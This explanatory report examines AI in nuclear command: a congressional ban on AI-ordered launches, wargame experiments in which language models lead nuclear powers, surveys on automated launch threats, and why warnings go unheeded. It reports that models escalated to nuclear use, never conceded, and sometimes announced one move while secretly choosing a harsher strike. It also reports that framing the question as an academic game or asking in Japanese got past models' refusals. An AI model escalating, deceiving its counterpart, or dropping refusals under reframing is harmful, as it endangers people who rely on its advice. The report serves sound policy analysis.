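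The negotiators were then considering attaching the act to a bill to keep the government open after 11 December. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) described the defence act as "in the final stages of negotiation". Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (2026) reported that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said on 3 December that the act was far enough along to pass if attached to another bill, and that its text might be released that weekend. Combining the bills would leave legislators little chance to restore an AI clause that the negotiators had dropped, because voting against the package could shut down the government.

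If Congress passes nothing before 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, so Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee and could put his text into next year's draft. The House would still have to agree to it, and Trump would have to sign the act or Congress would have to override his veto.

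## Experiments on AI in nuclear crises and their use in policy

The Senate committee's launch ban would bar the Pentagon from letting AI order a nuclear attack, but not from asking AI for advice about one. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no record to judge that advice by and have turned to experiments. Some have had language models play the leaders of nuclear powers in a crisis, and others have asked politicians how they would respond if a computer controlled the enemy's missiles.

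### Twenty-one imaginary crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports that all five language models tested in simplified conflicts showed some form of escalation. Some of the same researchers compared models with national-security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed.

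Payne (2026), of King's College London, thought such games were too short to show how reputation and past behaviour influence a crisis. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne set up 21 longer games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

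Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it meant to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored every option, with 0 for returning to the starting positions, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions of the options, not the scores.

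The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' numbers on the ladder, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear actions also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps up the ladder without the other side knowing it was an accident.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred the opponent, which de-escalated only 25% of the time.

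The models behaved quite differently. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost every one it played against another model. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games. In one of these, it mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would use only conventional forces. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into all-out war.

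The study quickly became well known. King's College London publicised the 95% figure in *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, and Axios repeated it in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* on 26 February 2026, the day Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

### What the 95% includes

Payne counts every action that scores 450 or more as tactical nuclear use. But two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities, which a model can make without firing anything. He notes that three times a model made such a threat without the full effects that follow nuclear use. If those were three separate games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon later, the number of games with real nuclear use would fall from 20 to 17, which is still 81% of all games.

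Accidents also inflate the totals. Two of the three all-out wars happened because an accident pushed GPT-5.2's choice up to 1,000, and only Gemini chose that option deliberately. An accident could also turn a threat into a first nuclear strike. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, specifically criticizes the accident rule. At 10% per action, a model that takes ten nuclear actions has about a 65% chance of at least one accident, and under Payne's rules accidents always escalate.

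The scoring rewarded aggression more generally. A model that chose a milder action than its opponent usually lost ground. Threats against cities earned much more territory once either side had used a nuclear weapon. An all-out attack led to mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn. Otherwise the attacker could win, whereas a real attacker would have to expect retaliation from submarines at sea.

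The prompts also pushed the models toward escalation. In one scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were warned that backing down would make allies defect. A model that escalated in response may have been following instructions fairly sensibly.

Payne reasonably replies that the same rules produced very different behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, so the rules did not force the models to escalate. But this is better evidence that the models differ than that any of them would use nuclear weapons 95% of the time under other rules. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes other AI simulations in which stalemates,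 pauses and hard bargaining were the most common outcomes. Every game between Payne's models had a winner, partly because a winner was decided on points under his rules if neither side had won outright.

The wording of a question also affects whether a model will answer it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) describes a test that gave nine models the same nine rounds of a crisis and asked for one final decision, changing only the language of the prompt. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A test that uses a game may therefore miss a refusal that an officer would meet in practice. It may also show how easily an officer could get around that refusal.

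Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. He used Gemini 3 Flash, which is from Google's cheaper line, and a version of Claude from May 2025. The effect of deadlines is hard to isolate because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes. He has published his code and results, so other researchers can change the rules and run the games again.

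### Machines and people

No people played Payne's game, so nobody knows whether they would have done better under the same rules. People do sometimes choose nuclear weapons in simulations. The RUSI author says tabletop exercises and the AI runs both suggested that nuclear use is most plausible when a situation is critical but doesn't threaten a country's existence, though this is one analyst's account and not a controlled comparison. People's answers can also change a lot with how researchers present the options, as they did in a survey, reported by Scientific American, about killing Iranian civilians with a nuclear weapon to save American troops.

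*I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) objects to treating games between AI models as wargames. Military wargames exist to study how people make decisions under pressure, and the players' discussion afterwards is often the most valuable part. A game between two models provides information only about models. Panda and Reddie would rather use AI to write scenarios, help the people who run the game and search the notes afterwards.

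They also think the escalation is easy to explain. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept a defeat. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and officials mostly express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training data. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 was so cautious without a deadline. Payne suspects that its training had rewarded it for avoiding harmful answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat overrode this caution. Both explanations are hard to test without access to the companies' training data.

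Panda and Reddie are right that Payne's games provide little evidence of what a president would do. But somebody deciding whether to buy a language model for a nuclear headquarters needs to know how the model behaves. The change in GPT-5.2 under deadlines is probably the most useful result for such a buyer, because a president deciding whether to launch on warning has only minutes. A model that gave cautious advice in a test without a deadline might give different advice under that pressure. The models acted as leaders, so the games did not test them as advisers, which is the job they would have in a headquarters. A more direct test would give the same crisis to officers with and without the software and compare their decisions.

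### If the computer makes the threat

Russia would struggle to make a convincing nuclear threat against NATO over a country it had just invaded, because carrying out the threat could destroy Russia too. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked whether automation would make the threat more believable. A computer would carry out a suicidal order unless somebody had programmed it not to. A leader who hands it the decision gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

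People in Britain were asked to imagine that Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO if it used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order.

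Members of the public each read one version. Because so few members of Parliament (MPs) took part, each MP read both, in random order.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and number of people | September 2023, 800 | February 2024, about 1,060 | October 2024, 117 |
| Did automation make them think Russia was more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No. They put the chance at about 39% either way. |
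| Did it make them more willing to back down? | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Did it make them expect an accidental launch more? | Yes, by over 13 percentage points | Yes | No |

The theory predicted that automation would work by making the threat more believable, but the MPs were more willing to back down even though they didn't find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with a computer, or may have thought a machine gave them a better excuse to offer voters. Both explanations are reasonable, but the survey results aren't enough to decide between them. The nine-point difference also amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs surveyed, and few of the 117 would have much say in a real crisis.

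In the scenario, everyone was told that the automated system was switched on. In reality, Putin would have to prove it, and he would be very unlikely to show NATO the source code. He would also have a reason to bluff, since a false claim would bring some of the benefit without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz accept this but argue that even a modest chance that the claim was true might make a government hesitate.

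If these findings are right, a country gives up an advantage when it promises to keep people in control. The AI Commission hoped that such promises would reassure rivals, but a country that expects to gain from an automatic system has a reason to break its promise or never make it. The effects are too small to suggest that many leaders would take the risk of using such a system. They matter most for a leader who is losing a war and has few other options.

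In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz turned their survey findings into advice. They say governments should threaten sanctions against anyone who builds an automated nuclear launch system and negotiate a binding treaty against automated launch, which each member would also write into its own law. NATO should practise its response to an automated threat in wargames. They also advise nuclear powers to make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy, so that fear of a surprise attack gives leaders less reason to automate. This would do less to discourage a country that wanted automation to bully its neighbours. They advise NATO countries against building automatic systems themselves, even though their own surveys suggest these would give a small advantage.

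### A test for each use of AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for a standard way to judge any proposal to use AI in nuclear command or in looking after warheads. The Pentagon could create one without a treaty. The paper's author is a fellow in a part-time programme for people with policy ideas.

Testers would measure how often a model confidently reports something false, using data like those it would handle in service, including secret data. They would watch officers use the software when tired, distracted or under pressure to see whether they trusted it too much. They would also attack it as an enemy might, for example by corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in the material it reads. The tests would be stricter for a program that warns a president of incoming missiles, where a mistake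 could start a war, than for one that predicts how warheads age, though the second might leak secrets if it were badly protected.

Watching tired officers would cover much of what Payne's games leave out, because it examines the person and the software together. But the memo doesn't say how much risk would be too much, or who could stop a project that failed. Saltini and Pan's proposed limit of one accidental launch in 10 million years would set a threshold, but engineers would struggle to show that a system met it. The two ideas might work better together, with the tests providing some of the probabilities that an event tree needs.

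Five organisations would write the framework, including Strategic Command and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would apply it. The memo also proposes that the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior defence and energy officials approve requirements for nuclear weapons. This is one of the easiest proposals to carry out, because the council could put them on a subcommittee without a new law.

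Other researchers have focused on explaining the choices. In a 2025 article, Herbert Lin offered what he called a "commonsense approach" to the costs and benefits of AI in nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's primer for officials describes what specialised AI tools already do in nuclear command.

The Pentagon may not be in a hurry to use AI in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that this use was "clearly taking a back seat" there. Some work continued, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattacks, but the department was more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. This sounds different from Strategic Command's claim that AI is integral to its mission, though the command also does a lot of planning and analysis. A framework covering only warheads and NC3 could therefore miss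 the tools the Pentagon is adopting fastest.

The framework for assessing AI models in section 1533 of the 2026 defence act is the official measure closest to the federation's request, but the resemblance is too general to show that anyone borrowed from the memo. The memo names no office that has agreed to its plan.

Payne's study appeared less than four months before the Senate committee approved its launch ban and may have made the ban easier to defend, but Congress didn't get the idea from it. Legislators had proposed a similar ban in 2023, and accounts of the new text credit a few senators and the dispute with Anthropic.

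Schwartz and Horowitz had closer ties to government. The Air Force's research office and a Pentagon social-science programme paid for part of their work, and Horowitz is a former senior Pentagon official. Those ties gave them a good chance of being heard by officials, but neither of their articles names a government that has acted on the results.

In January 2024, Scharre and Depp called for nuclear powers to agree on human control, and that November China and the United States did so. American officials had already been working toward such an agreement for a couple of years, so their article probably supported that effort rather than started it.

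## Why well-known warnings go unanswered

Payne's finding of nuclear use in 95% of games between language models soon made the news, but nobody has named a government that changed a decision because of it. By contrast, President Kennedy ordered locks on nuclear weapons after warnings that hardly anyone outside the government had heard.

| Warning | Route | Official response | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
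| Someone could set off a nuclear weapon without orders. | Secret studies, weapons engineers and a congressional committee | Kennedy ordered locks on the weapons in NATO commands. | Technical fix |
| Decoys and software errors would defeat missile defences. | Articles, protests, Congress and talks with Soviet scientists | The ABM Treaty limited defences in 1972. Later presidents still pursued Star Wars and Golden Dome. | A treaty, then very little |
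| A computer fault could lead to a launch on warning. | Congressional inquiries, former officers and a campaign group | Engineers repaired the computers and Congress ordered a safety review. Presidents kept the option to launch. | Technical fix and law, but only words on launch policy |
| Autonomous weapons would kill without proper human control. | Geneva talks and the UN General Assembly | Governments gave themselves two years to draft an instrument that may not bind anyone. | Words |
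| China could overtake the United States in AI. | A commission that wrote clauses for Congress | Congress put 19 of its recommendations into one act. | Law |
| AI is unfit for certain military uses. | Employees protested, and a company refused contract terms. | The Pentagon turned to other companies. | Change of supplier |
| A machine might one day order a nuclear attack. | The same commission and a former staff member in the White House | The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop, and Biden and Xi made a narrower statement. | Words |
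| AI could weaken the safeguards on nuclear weapons. | Bills, advocacy groups and committee staff | Congress passed a statement of policy. A ban on launch by AI is still under negotiation. | Law with no enforceable duty |
| Language models may escalate a nuclear crisis. | Published experiments and press coverage | No known decision | Nothing |

Some of the most publicized warnings got the weakest responses, probably because people with an easy request don't need publicity. Chris McGuire could suggest a sentence to his colleagues, whereas campaigners who want Russia and the United States to give up a weapon have to try everything, including publicity. Publicity isn't necessarily harmful. Protests in the suburbs helped to stop Sentinel, and engineers repaired the computers after the false alarm of November 1979, which the National Security Archive says leaked quickly to The Washington Post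 and The New York Times.

### Attention without a decision

The Doomsday Clock is probably the best-known warning about nuclear war. Manhattan Project scientists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 and introduced the Clock two years later. Midnight stands for a catastrophe that humanity brings on itself. A board of experts sets the time each year after consulting a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 the experts set the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) criticizes the major powers for not heeding the previous year's warning.

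It is hard to see how a government could have acted on the Doomsday Clock's warning, because the setting combines nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered pathogens and AI in one number that no official is responsible for. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Clock, also makes some requests, such as that the United States, Russia and China discuss guidelines for AI in nuclear command. But it addresses them to national leaders in general, with no draft text or deadline, so nobody has to refuse. If the three governments did hold such talks, the Clock would deserve little of the credit, because many others had asked for the same thing.

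The Doomsday Clock was still at 85 seconds to midnight in September 2026, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists won the Miwon Peace Prize in Seoul. Ban Ki-moon, a former UN secretary-general, praised the Clock and said that too few governments were willing to show courage (The Korea Times, *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win*, 2026). *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders had met at the Vatican in July and warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was rapidly eroding human control. They urged world leaders to halt the AI and nuclear arms races and the public to mobilise.

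Judging the Doomsday Clock only as lobbying would be unfair. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Clock, describes itself as a media organisation, and its president, Alexandra Bell, says the Clock is not a prediction. The Clock may attract readers and young scientists who later work on narrower proposals, though this influence would be very hard to measure.

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why attention to a problem so often leads to no action. He described three separate streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and the public mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually for a short time, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer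 and Zahariadis explain. According to the Commons Library, a collection of material for campaigners, a window closes when the crisis passes, an important person leaves, no single proposal emerges, or people think the problem has been fixed.

The locks fit this theory well. Members of the congressional committee had seen the problem at NATO bases in Europe, an engineer had already invented the switch, and Kennedy had just taken office. In 1980 the opportunity for change ended early because engineers had repairs to offer while Congress was paying attention, and the problem seemed to be over once the faulty chip was out of the computers. In 1997, long after the fright had passed, Bruce Blair and his colleagues published their proposals for slowing down a launch.

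Kingdon's theory, which is about competition for attention, does not explain the 2022 pledge well. There had been no crisis, and by McGuire's account the sentence got in because officials were busy with other things. A request that officials can grant without giving anything up may only need to avoid opposition. Some policy windows also open on a schedule, which gives outsiders a date to prepare for. The AI Commission used two of these, the Nuclear Posture Review and the annual defence act.

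*Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* notes that Kingdon drew his evidence from American health and transport policy. Officials in those fields keep far fewer secrets than defense officials do. Kingdon also wrote mainly about how subjects get onto the agenda. Adoption requires more, since officials must choose one idea over its rivals and make it formal policy, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). *Alive and Kicking at 40*, by Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, describes how researchers have since extended the theory to those later stages.

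Cairney (2017) complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars apply Kingdon's theory superficially because its metaphor is flexible enough to fit almost anything. The complaint is fair here too, because it is much easier to say after Kennedy's order that a policy window had been open than to predict which crisis will open one.

### Who could have said yes

If no office is responsible for a danger, outsiders have nobody to persuade. American nuclear command contains more than 200 programmes, and the people running each one can treat AI as somebody else's responsibility. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), experts at a roundtable in February 2026 said that officials often don't understand current AI models well enough to write precise rules for them, and that developers don't understand nuclear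 operations well enough to foresee how their models would behave there. Warnings can also go unanswered when someone clearly has the authority to act. The president can end the option to launch on warning, and several presidents have considered relying on it less, but the option remains.

In Geneva, a majority of the convention's members wanted to negotiate on autonomous weapons, but a few countries used the consensus rule to stop them. Without that rule, campaigners might already have a treaty, but probably one that the United States and Russia had not joined. The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, and in 2025 it called for human control of nuclear command. The nuclear powers withheld their support, and the resolution did not require them to do anything.

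Secrecy makes public criticism harder, but it does little to explain which warnings officials accept. Golden Dome's critics can't check its design because it is secret. Critics could read the proposed design for Star Wars, though, and its budget still grew. The locks on nuclear weapons came out of secret work by people with security clearances.

The military can easily ignore a company's refusal if another company will do the work, as Google's employees and Anthropic found. It may also ignore a supplier that has no rivals. The armed services had almost nowhere else to get Sandia's safer box for arming nuclear bombs, yet they at first refused to pay for it. Sandia recommended the new box but did not threaten to stop supplying the old one.

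### What the remedy would cost

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan writes that the commands in charge of American nuclear weapons "have been asked to do the impossible" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). Peter Feaver, another political scientist, called the conflict between constant readiness and perfect safety the "always/never dilemma".

A more reliable computer helps prevent mistaken launches and keeps quick launches possible. A switch that delays a launch by several hours also makes a mistaken launch less likely, but it rules out a quick one, so it interferes with what missile crews see as their job. This difference explains the response to the false alarms better than anything else considered here.

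But the services also thought the locks threatened readiness, and they lost that argument. Kennedy outranked them, a congressional committee was pressing him, and the money came from another agency's budget. In Sagan and Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan describes a similar case in China. In the 1970s the officers in charge of China's missiles kept asking for more of them but did little to protect the ones they had. The missiles got good camouflage and hiding places in caves only after Mao Zedong approved a weapons institute's report in 1975. Objections from the officers in charge may therefore block a change only if nobody above them insists on it.

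Fear of a rival gives officials a reason to reject anything that would slow them down. Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy treats delay as a greater risk than imperfect AI. Pranay Vaddi gives another example in ChinaTalk. He can imagine countries agreeing, in calmer times, not to threaten each other's missile submarines. The United States would gain from such an agreement because it relies heavily on its own submarines. But in a nuclear war it would want to find the enemy's submarines, so Vaddi doesn't expect it to give up AI that could help.

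The same fear had the opposite effect in 1972, when it gave the United States a reason to limit missile defences on both sides. Each country could also watch the other's radars and interceptor sites from space. Satellites can't see submarine-hunting software, so a similar agreement on AI would be much harder.

Vague wording can settle an argument without changing what governments do. The 2022 pledge covers only "critical" actions, and the Geneva text calls for "control and judgment", so governments with very different practices can accept both. Precise proposals can fail too. Blair's group specified which switch technicians should open in each silo, but no president has adopted the plan. Vague wording can also be a useful start. In 1960 a Pentagon directive called for "positive measures" against unauthorised use without defining them, and Kennedy ordered the locks two years later.

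At the roundtable, participants said that debate makes no progress when people treat "AI" as a single thing. They wanted proposals to name the system, the nuclear function it would touch and the control people would keep. A proposal like that may still fail, but an official has to answer it more directly.

### The test tape of 1962

AI has never started a nuclear war, so officials can treat the danger as speculative. Sagan's research suggests that military organisations learn very little from near-accidents, which in theory should help to persuade officials that the danger is real.

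On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD heard that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The staff discovered only when nothing exploded that a radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating an attack. Sagan describes two more incidents from the same crisis. Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California and then launched the tenth over the Pacific as scheduled, without considering how the launch might look to Soviet intelligence. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When investigators came, somebody altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities.

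According to Sagan, the military did not change the relevant procedures after any of the three. Seventeen years later, another simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live displays.

Sagan argues that warnings go unanswered because of conflicts of interest inside the organisation. Commanders prefer to blame an operator because that clears them, and firing one person costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they report as few incidents as they can. Strong loyalty can make matters worse if people start to worry about the organisation's reputation and dismiss outside criticism.

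He builds on the work of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands, with too little slack to stop a fault from spreading. Adding a safety device to such a system can create a new danger. Strategic Air Command worried that if its radar station at Thule in Greenland went silent, nobody would know whether the cause was a broken link or a Soviet attack. NORAD put sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion, and Strategic Air Command also kept a bomber armed with nuclear weapons circling overhead to watch the station. If the bomber had crashed and one of its weapons had exploded, the sensors would have reported a Soviet attack.

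In 1968 a B-52 crashed near Thule. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium for miles, but there was no nuclear explosion. Civilian officials ended the routine flights of armed bombers, and the government set stricter limits on the probability of an accidental detonation. The damage led to more change than the near-accidents of 1962 had, but Strategic Air Command still planned to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

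Officials sometimes act before any damage occurs. Kennedy ordered locks on nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one without permission, and governments banned blinding lasers before armies brought them into general use.

Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND and Pentagon analyst, came to believe that the most dangerous practices in national security reflect top officials' priorities, such as getting re-elected or avoiding blame for past actions, and that these usually outrank safety. This could explain why officials keep quiet about a danger, but not why presidents with the same concerns ordered locks in one case and left missiles on alert in another.

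### Rejected or ignored

Officials sometimes listen to a warning and disagree with it, though the outsiders who gave it often assume that nobody listened. After the alarms of 1980, Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter "I consider the situation to be very serious", according to the National Security Archive. But he trusted officers to catch any error, so he did not change the launch option.

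Others have defended that confidence on more general grounds. Kenneth Waltz, who debates Sagan in their book, argues that nuclear powers will look after their weapons because they have every incentive to. Vaddi says that better weapon designs and controls have made the old kinds of accidents and false alarms much less likely, though not impossible. Even Sagan thinks the American commands were more successful during the Cold War than anyone should have expected.

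The history of near-accidents can't settle the matter, because in each one something went wrong and something else prevented a disaster. Sagan gives more weight to the failures, while Brown gave more to the recoveries.

To tell whether a warning was rejected or neglected, a researcher can look for a reason recorded at the time, an analysis of the warning itself, and a named decision-maker. President Obama's refusal to take missiles off alert in 2010 does well on all three. His administration considered the idea in its review and gave a reason, and he was responsible for the result. Obama did not ignore his critics, though he may still have been wrong. Sagan argues in *On the Brink* that no goal for the nuclear arsenal requires keeping more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger.

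Other decisions look more like neglect. The State Department dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons from its declaration on military AI without a public explanation. When a House committee asked for quarterly reports on NORAD's computers, the Pentagon replied that this was too much work, but offered little analysis to support its answer.

This check can mislead in both directions. Officials can later invent a good reason for something they never considered, so the document's date matters. A careful analysis may also be classified, and a reasoned decision will then look like neglect for decades. Congress can reduce the problem by demanding reasons when a decision is made, as it now does when the Pentagon waives the senior reviews of an autonomous weapon.

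### Too few cases

Nine cases are far too few to test eight explanations properly. If each explanation either applies to a case or doesn't, there are 256 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. Several explanations also tend to apply together. For example, de-alerting would threaten a core mission, no false alarm has yet caused a launch, and much of the evidence is secret, so it is hard to say which mattered most to the presidents who rejected de-alerting.

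The cases are also mostly American, because American records are the easiest to get. The Soviet military, for example, rejected a version of Perimeter that would have launched missiles without any officers involved. If an outside scientist helped persuade it to keep the officers, that would be one of the most important successes of this kind, and it would be missing from the table.

Even in the United States, successes leave better records than failures. A law or presidential order is easy to find, and advocacy groups announce their victories, but a memo that an official read and put away may never become public. This bias especially affects comparisons between secret and public warnings. Historians know a lot about the locks because a president ordered them and archivists later published the papers. They have much less reason to look for secret advice that had no effect, so quiet persuasion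 may fail about as often as public campaigning.
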